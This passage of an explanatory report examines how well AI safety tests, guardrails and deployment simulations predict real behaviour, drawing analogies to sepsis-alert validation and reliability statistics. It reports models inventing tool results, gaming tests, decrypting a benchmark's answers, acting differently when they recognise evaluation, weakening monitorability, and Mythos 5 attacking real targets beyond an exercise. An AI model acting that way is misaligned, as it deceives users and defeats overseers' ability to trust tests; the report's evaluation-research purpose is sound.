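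Epic disputed the study's conclusions, arguing that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4 per cent reduction in sepsis deaths. The threshold objection is weak, because Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a higher one would have missed more cases. The South Carolina result addresses the more important question of utility, but an association can't establish that the alerts saved lives.

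Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the explanation about timing on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. Some decline is natural because less information is available earlier in a hospital stay. But the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from decisions doctors had already made.

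The first version of the Epic sepsis model performed differently at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations in which the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, as expected from spectrum bias.

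Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results broadly supported the developer's. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site.

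False alarms remained common. With each site's threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, 0.92, but 20 per cent of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26 per cent at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients. The thresholds needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

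By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The 2026 study gives good evidence of clinical validity at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. It did not test whether the model reduced deaths, so the model's clinical utility is still unproven.

### Guardrails as diagnostic tests

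In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested two of Meta's guardrails on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 inputs in total. Fomin works for Zenity, an AI security company, and was comparing the guardrails with his own detector. The figures below are the percentages of each kind of input that the guardrails flagged.

| Inputs | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 |
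| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 37.3 | 27.4 |
| Harmless inputs | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Neither product has a single sensitivity. Llama Guard caught almost all plain harmful requests, which it was trained to catch, but under a third of jailbreaks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), by other researchers, reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85 per cent of one set of violations and 54 per cent of a set of prompt injections, and wrongly blocked 9 to 10 per cent of acceptable inputs. Llama Guard flagged 97.4 per cent of plain harmful requests and 3.0 per cent of harmless inputs. If one message in 10,000 were a plain harmful request and the rest were harmless, those rates would produce about 97 correct flags and 30,000 false ones per million messages.

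Specificity varied too. Fomin's own detector wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of one set of harmless questions but 17.4 per cent of ordinary business emails from the Enron collection. A firm using it to screen email would get far more false alarms than it would expect from the first figure.

Detectors of this kind show a gap much like the one between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Researchers have reported AUCs above 0.99 for them, usually on test examples from the same sources as the training examples. Fomin got 0.996 that way. When he trained the detector on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912. With three other underlying models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. The detector had probably learned, in part, to recognise which dataset an input came from.

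A university study of ten guardrails, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), found a larger drop in accuracy. The most accurate guardrail, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0 per cent of public prompts but 33.8 per cent of 145 prompts written for the study. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that some guardrails had been trained on the public prompts.

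However, more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a lenient filter would look more accurate on the public set. This can't explain most of the drop, because the study's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught at least 85 per cent of the harmful public prompts and at most 36 per cent of the harmful new ones. But the new prompts may have been harder, and Young's results do not show how much of the drop came from difficulty and how much from unfamiliarity.

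At best, all these figures measure clinical validity. To assess utility, a researcher has to compare the whole system with and without the guardrail. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) stresses that an attack the guardrail misses causes harm only if the model behind it would have complied. A guardrail also adds little when it blocks requests the model would have refused anyway, just as an alert adds little when the doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

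Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in simulated environments in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Their guardrails predict the consequences of an AI agent's next action, and either advise the agent or block the action until it proposes a better one. On office tasks, blocking raised the safety scores of all four agents tested. GPT-5.6 Terra's safety score rose from 72.5 to 78.3, while its score for completing tasks fell from 89.8 to 85.2. On household tasks, the share that GLM-5.3-Flash completed with confirmed safety fell from 28.3 to 21.2 per cent. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens (units of text a model processes) on the office tasks and about three times as many on the household ones.

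The guardrails that only gave advice show how a surrogate can mislead in AI. On the office tasks, agents that received a prediction changed their planned action 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues calculated the rate of safety improvement on a different set of cases, and it was at most 20 per cent. A seller that counted changed actions as prevented harms would greatly overstate the benefit.

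### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a tumour, people who want to misuse a chatbot can learn what its guardrail catches and try something else. They can also try repeatedly, and even a guardrail that catches most attempts may let one through. Fomin notes that testing on unfamiliar datasets does not measure resistance to people who adapt, and cites Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve recent defences with attacks that adapted to them. Sensitivity measured on fixed examples is therefore more informative about careless or accidental misuse than about determined attackers.

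Guardrails also remove some of the evidence needed to judge them, because nobody sees what the chatbot would have replied to a message that a filter blocked. Sepsis alerts cause a milder version of this problem, because they can change which tests and drugs doctors order, and those orders help determine who counts as having sepsis. The chatbot firm could run the filter for a while without blocking anything, only recording what it would have blocked, but the firm would knowingly leave customers without that protection.

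The timescales also differ. Michigan published its results about three years after Epic released the first sepsis model, and many hospitals were still using that model in 2025. An AI company may replace its model several times in three years. This especially affects guardrails that are probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity, because updating that model changes their input. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a check in which researchers keep the probe and its threshold fixed, update the model, and compare the false positive rates before and after. They count the guardrail as damaged if the rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. They also compare sensitivity, because a lower false positive rate can mean that the probe has stopped flagging harmful inputs too.

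## Do AI safety tests predict behaviour after release?

Hospitals record who develops sepsis, so the Michigan researchers could compare Epic's alerts with what happened to patients. Checking a chatbot's safety tests in the same way means measuring how it behaves in conversations with real users, and usually only the developer has those conversations. OpenAI has published such a check. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with what the models did after release. The "representative prompts" in the GPT-5.4 system card came from the same project.

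### How deployment simulation works

The researchers start with a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list, and they add any important ones. They then finalize the grading instructions for each category, and an AI grader labels every reply. The share of replies flagged in each category is the forecast for that category. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real replies.

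Suppose the chatbot firm replays 100,000 of last month's conversations through its updated chatbot, and the grader flags 30 replies for encouraging self-harm. The firm forecasts a rate of 30 per 100,000. If the grader flags 45 of 100,000 replies after release, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5. Because the test prompts are ordinary user messages, the firm doesn't have to guess how much harder they are than the messages the chatbot usually gets.

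The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have answered the new model or how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at how that model had behaved.

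They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses the scores on challenging prompts that OpenAI reports in its system cards. The other assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The results varied widely between categories, as these five show. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
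|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple, which nobody could have inferred from the previous model's rate. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall in the rate, but it rose to 21 times the forecast.

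A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92 per cent) where the rate of a category of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next. Predictions from the challenging prompts were right in 7 of the 13 (54 per cent). Three of their six misses were on extremism, where every version had passed every prompt, so the scores gave no prediction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective. The simulation still looks better, but a few different outcomes would have changed the percentages a lot.

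OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. However, the published rates for GPT-5.4 show that using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have done about as well as the simulation. That forecast also has a median error of about 1.5-fold, and its correlation with the actual rates is about 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the actual rates, because some behaviours are common and others rare in every version.

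### The three preregistered hypotheses

Williams and colleagues had registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance, along with the way they would score them. If the grader flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the score for that category is:

score = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

The score is lower when the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. The researchers averaged the difference in score between two forecasting methods across the categories, then calculated how often a difference at least that favourable to the simulation would arise by chance.

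The results did not support the first hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. A few common behaviours largely determined that average. Presenting untrue information as true affected it about 70 times as much as extremism did, mostly because it was about 70 times as common. If the researchers had left out both untrue information and calculator hacking, the simulation would have had the better average, but if they had left out false statements about tools, it would have done much worse. The test therefore gives no support for preferring the simulation overall, though it doesn't show that the simulation is useless. It also provides little evidence about rare, serious harms.

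The simulation did better than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 that were more stable. The first result supports the simulation less than it seems to, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on categories that changed, and a developer learns which ones those are only after release. However, a no-change forecast can never predict that an update will make a model's behaviour worse. It would have predicted no increase in sycophancy from the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

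The second hypothesis was that the simulation would predict more accurately than rates estimated from the challenging prompts, in the nine categories that had such prompts. It did, but after seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in how it had calculated the prompt-based estimates. Correcting the mistake made those estimates more accurate and raised p from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers therefore advise against treating the result as confirmatory.

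The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more. An audit of the real conversations found none, consistent with the hypothesis. At that rate the sample would contain about 20 examples, and the calculation assumes that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is thin. A retrospective audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations showed that the method would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

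OpenAI could not have used the GPT-5.4 results above to decide whether to release the model, because they come from forecasts that were revised after the release. The team registered its first set in early March 2026, which it says was before the release. On 20 April, it registered a revised set from a more realistic version of the simulation, and it began looking at the outcomes the next day. The researchers hadn't seen the outcomes when they revised the forecasts, but OpenAI calls the revised set "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision. With the first set, the simulation did not significantly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against the challenging prompts).

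### Why forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product, or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on users' real conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between the simulated and actual rates then had to come from the simulation's set-up. The set-up was the main cause of the largest errors. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

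The researchers generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and they suspect this was the main cause of the mismatch. They say they have since fixed it. This gives some reason to expect better forecasts for later models, though only the accuracy of those forecasts can confirm it.

The behaviour being predicted also changes after release. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within a single model's release than between one model and the next. OpenAI updates system prompts and makes other adjustments while a model is in use, which may explain some of the variation. Nobody can predict from a pre-release test of the model an adjustment that the company makes a month later. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, which should at least keep the forecast from starting out of date.

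### Limits of the comparison

OpenAI took its conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. People who plan to misuse a chatbot may well prefer settings that keep their conversations out of the sample, so the rates could be too low for the behaviour that worries safety researchers most.

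Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can also hide the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader misses half of the replies that encourage self-harm. The forecast and the measured rate will then both be half the true rate, so they will agree even though both are wrong. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had checked for its system cards, and acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. The study therefore tests whether simulated replies predict the labels on real replies, and does not follow users to find out whether the replies hurt anyone.

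For categories that involve deception, the grader also reads the model's private written reasoning. If a model intends to deceive but doesn't write that down, the grader may miss the deception in both the simulation and real use. This problem may be growing. When Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, they found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

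OpenAI says the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and the company still relies on red teaming and targeted tests for rare catastrophic failures. The simulation may also fail when a new model can do something its predecessor could not, because nobody has yet asked the old model to do it.

AI agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, search the web or change a database, and a developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. They gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They then asked a third model to pick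 the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5 per cent when it had all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The simulation also roughly reproduced GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in this work. That is good evidence of realism, but reproducing an existing model's rates is easier than forecasting a new model's. The paper forecasts how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent but doesn't compare those forecasts with what GPT-5.5 later did.

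### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the rate in each category with the rate in real use.

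The correlation was 0.65, and 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could use such estimates to tell common failures from rare ones, but an estimate of 10 bad replies per 100,000 would not support a claim that the real rate is below 20. Tests based on WildChat also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the original chats predate that behaviour by more than a year.

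Williams and colleagues had only modest success using WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would do better in a category. They were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations.

The estimates were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work in the background. The average error in these categories was about 37 times as large as in the others. Since nearly all the estimates were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for much of that average. WildChat contains mostly short chats without tools, so its poor predictions of agents' behaviour are unsurprising.

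Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though the estimates for concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also tried WildChat on 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misalignment. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This is convergent validity, because two quite different tests agree, but neither ranking has been checked against behaviour in real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly measure ordinary quality, such as how well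 a model handles uncertainty. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### When a model recognises the test

A test can predict behaviour after release only if the model behaves similarly when nobody is testing it. This may not hold if the model has *evaluation awareness*, meaning it recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested might behave worse with customers.

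Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. OpenAI reports that the model classed 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

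A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested during a task. The researchers so also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They found such statements in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

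This is one of the best arguments for the simulation, though the check was slightly easier than a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun. In a forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that it didn't write them.

Newer models may more often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports a finding by the organisation Neo Research that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being evaluated.

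A figure such as 96 per cent makes a good test result harder to trust, but it doesn't show how the model would act if it didn't suspect a test. For Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator examined each transcript of an automated behaviour test using tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the model's awareness.

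### Does awareness make the results look better or worse?

One way to estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) did this by adding a line to a task that tempts AI agents to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With it, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly moved, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single, rather obvious trap and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, though, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could make cheating look about a fifth as common as it would otherwise be.

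*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found a gap in the other direction. It compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, in which an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For example, an agent might mistake a test of caution for one of persistence and continue despite a warning it would otherwise heed.

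Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the right or the wrong purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. These results are compatible with the Fable experiment, since the models and tasks differ and the line added for Fable also hinted at the purpose by mentioning agents' behaviour. But they mean that a developer can't correct for an agent's awareness of being tested by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than behaviour in the test.

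A model may also recognise a particular benchmark. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, and correct answers obtained that way are not evidence of skill at searching.

Models can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned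 that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the evaluation explains the difference. Either would produce a good score on a test that the model recognises, so a higher score on such a test can't settle the disagreement.

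## How much can a clean test result rule out?

Even if a chatbot behaves the same in tests as it does with customers, a test can miss a failure because the failure is rare. Suppose the chatbot firm draws 520 messages at random from its customers' conversations, has the chatbot answer each one once, and finds no harmful reply. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher, and a short calculation puts a limit on how much higher.

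### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one reply is harmful. If the replies are independent, the chance that all n of them are acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 520 replies, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.58 per cent and the exact formula gives 0.57 per cent, so the clean run is compatible with about 5,700 harmful replies per million. At any higher rate, the firm would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the firm would need about three million clean replies.

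Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied it to published reports on keyhole surgery to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the reports mentioned a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the study.

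An upper limit can be far above the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses two contrast agents used in radiology. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's rate. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior, their beliefs before seeing the data. They expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and think it 95 per cent likely to be less than five times as risky. After the 167 patients, their estimate of the risk is 0.022 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that it is below 0.11 per cent.

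The result depends heavily on the prior. For the same 167 patients, priors meant to represent ignorance give upper limits from almost zero to 1.8 per cent. An AI developer could argue for a prior that its new model is probably about as safe as the last one, but it would have to defend that belief, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that such a belief can be wrong.

Using the upper limit in a further calculation can also mislead. The newborn daughter of one of the researchers was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her calculated chance of having the disorder was 1.8 per cent using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false positive rate, but 5.3 per cent using the researchers' best estimate. Similarly, a firm that assumes the highest plausible false alarm rate for its guardrail will be too quick to dismiss the alarms.

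### Which cases count

The limit applies only to the population from which the firm drew its cases. AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, also has 520 prompts. A clean run on it is evidence about similar requests, but it sets no limit on the failure rate among customers' messages, because all the failures could come from a kind of message that the benchmark lacks.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 real queries from a public collection of chats. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so they don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

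The rule also assumes that each prompt provides new information. Suppose the firm wrote its 520 prompts from 52 templates, with ten versions of each that differ only in the name of a drug. If the chatbot always handles the ten versions alike, the firm has really run 52 tests, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 to 5.6 per cent. Usually the versions are related but not identical in effect, and survey statisticians estimate an effective sample size:

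effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1.1 per cent. Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. In this example, that model gives a limit of about 0.8 per cent.

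Kaur found a related problem in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. This implies a per-prompt rate between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

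Failures, like prompts, can cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that about 82 per cent of a small model's failures on one template for school mathematics problems occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Random sampling would estimate the average failure rate correctly, but the rate would be much higher for a pupil whose problem had 2/7 in that position.

### Telling two failure rates apart

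The likelihood ratio, which an earlier section applied to a filter's flags, can also measure the evidence in a clean run. It is the chance of a clean run if the model is unsafe, divided by the chance if the model is safe:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − unsafe rate) ÷ (1 − safe rate)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the safe one. Suppose the firm wants to know whether its failure rate is 0.1 per cent or 0.05 per cent. All 520 replies would be acceptable 59 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 77 per cent of the time at the lower, so the ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. If the firm had thought the two rates equally likely, it should now put the chance of the higher one at 44 per cent, only slightly below the 50 per cent it started with.

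The same clean run is much more informative about common failures. For rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent the ratio is 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. Kaur calculates how many clean results a developer needs for different purposes:

| Clean results needed | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To bring the upper limit down to this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
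| To cut the odds of this rate, against half of it, 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| To cut those odds 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| To cut those odds 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is unsafe need to fall depends on the stakes. A regulator that starts with even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the result in the last row.

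The comparisons in the lower three rows are demanding because each sets a rate against one only half as high. When the hypotheses are further apart, a modest test can be decisive. For example, 520 clean replies favour a rate of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by a factor of about 110. Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data. Kaur estimates that a developer testing two models separately needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

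Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research arm, but anyone can check the algebra behind the results with a calculator. The failure rates are assumptions, though, and good measurements for the most serious harms are scarce.

### Tests that safe and unsafe models fail alike

The same formula applies to red teaming if the two rates are the chances that the red team breaks an unsafe model and a safe one. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If its one attempt to break the firm's chatbot fails, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, so the odds that the chatbot is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value.

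Now suppose the team would break either kind of model 90 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 1 whether the team succeeds (0.90 ÷ 0.90) or not (0.10 ÷ 0.10), so neither result is evidence about the chatbot, even though the attack almost always works. A poor definition of failure can cause this. For example, if a test asks which household cleaners people should never mix and counts any answer as harmful, both safe and unsafe chatbots will fail nearly every time.

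A high attack success rate therefore does not prove that a test is good. Kaur recommends that developers also run the procedure on a model they know has the dangerous capability, to see how often the procedure finds the problem. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring how often the procedure breaks a safe model is harder, because developers first need a model they know is safe.

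### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers found that testing had limits decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

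Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000 hours. Engineers would therefore have to observe a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more. By the same reasoning, the chatbot firm has only about an even chance that its next 520 replies will contain no failures.

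Later fixes help less than earlier ones, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their standard would take about 1.3 years. AI developers share some of this advantage because they can run many conversations at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, but that doubts about the test set-up and the judging of results then mattered more. For a chatbot,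 the grader does this judging. They also stressed that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

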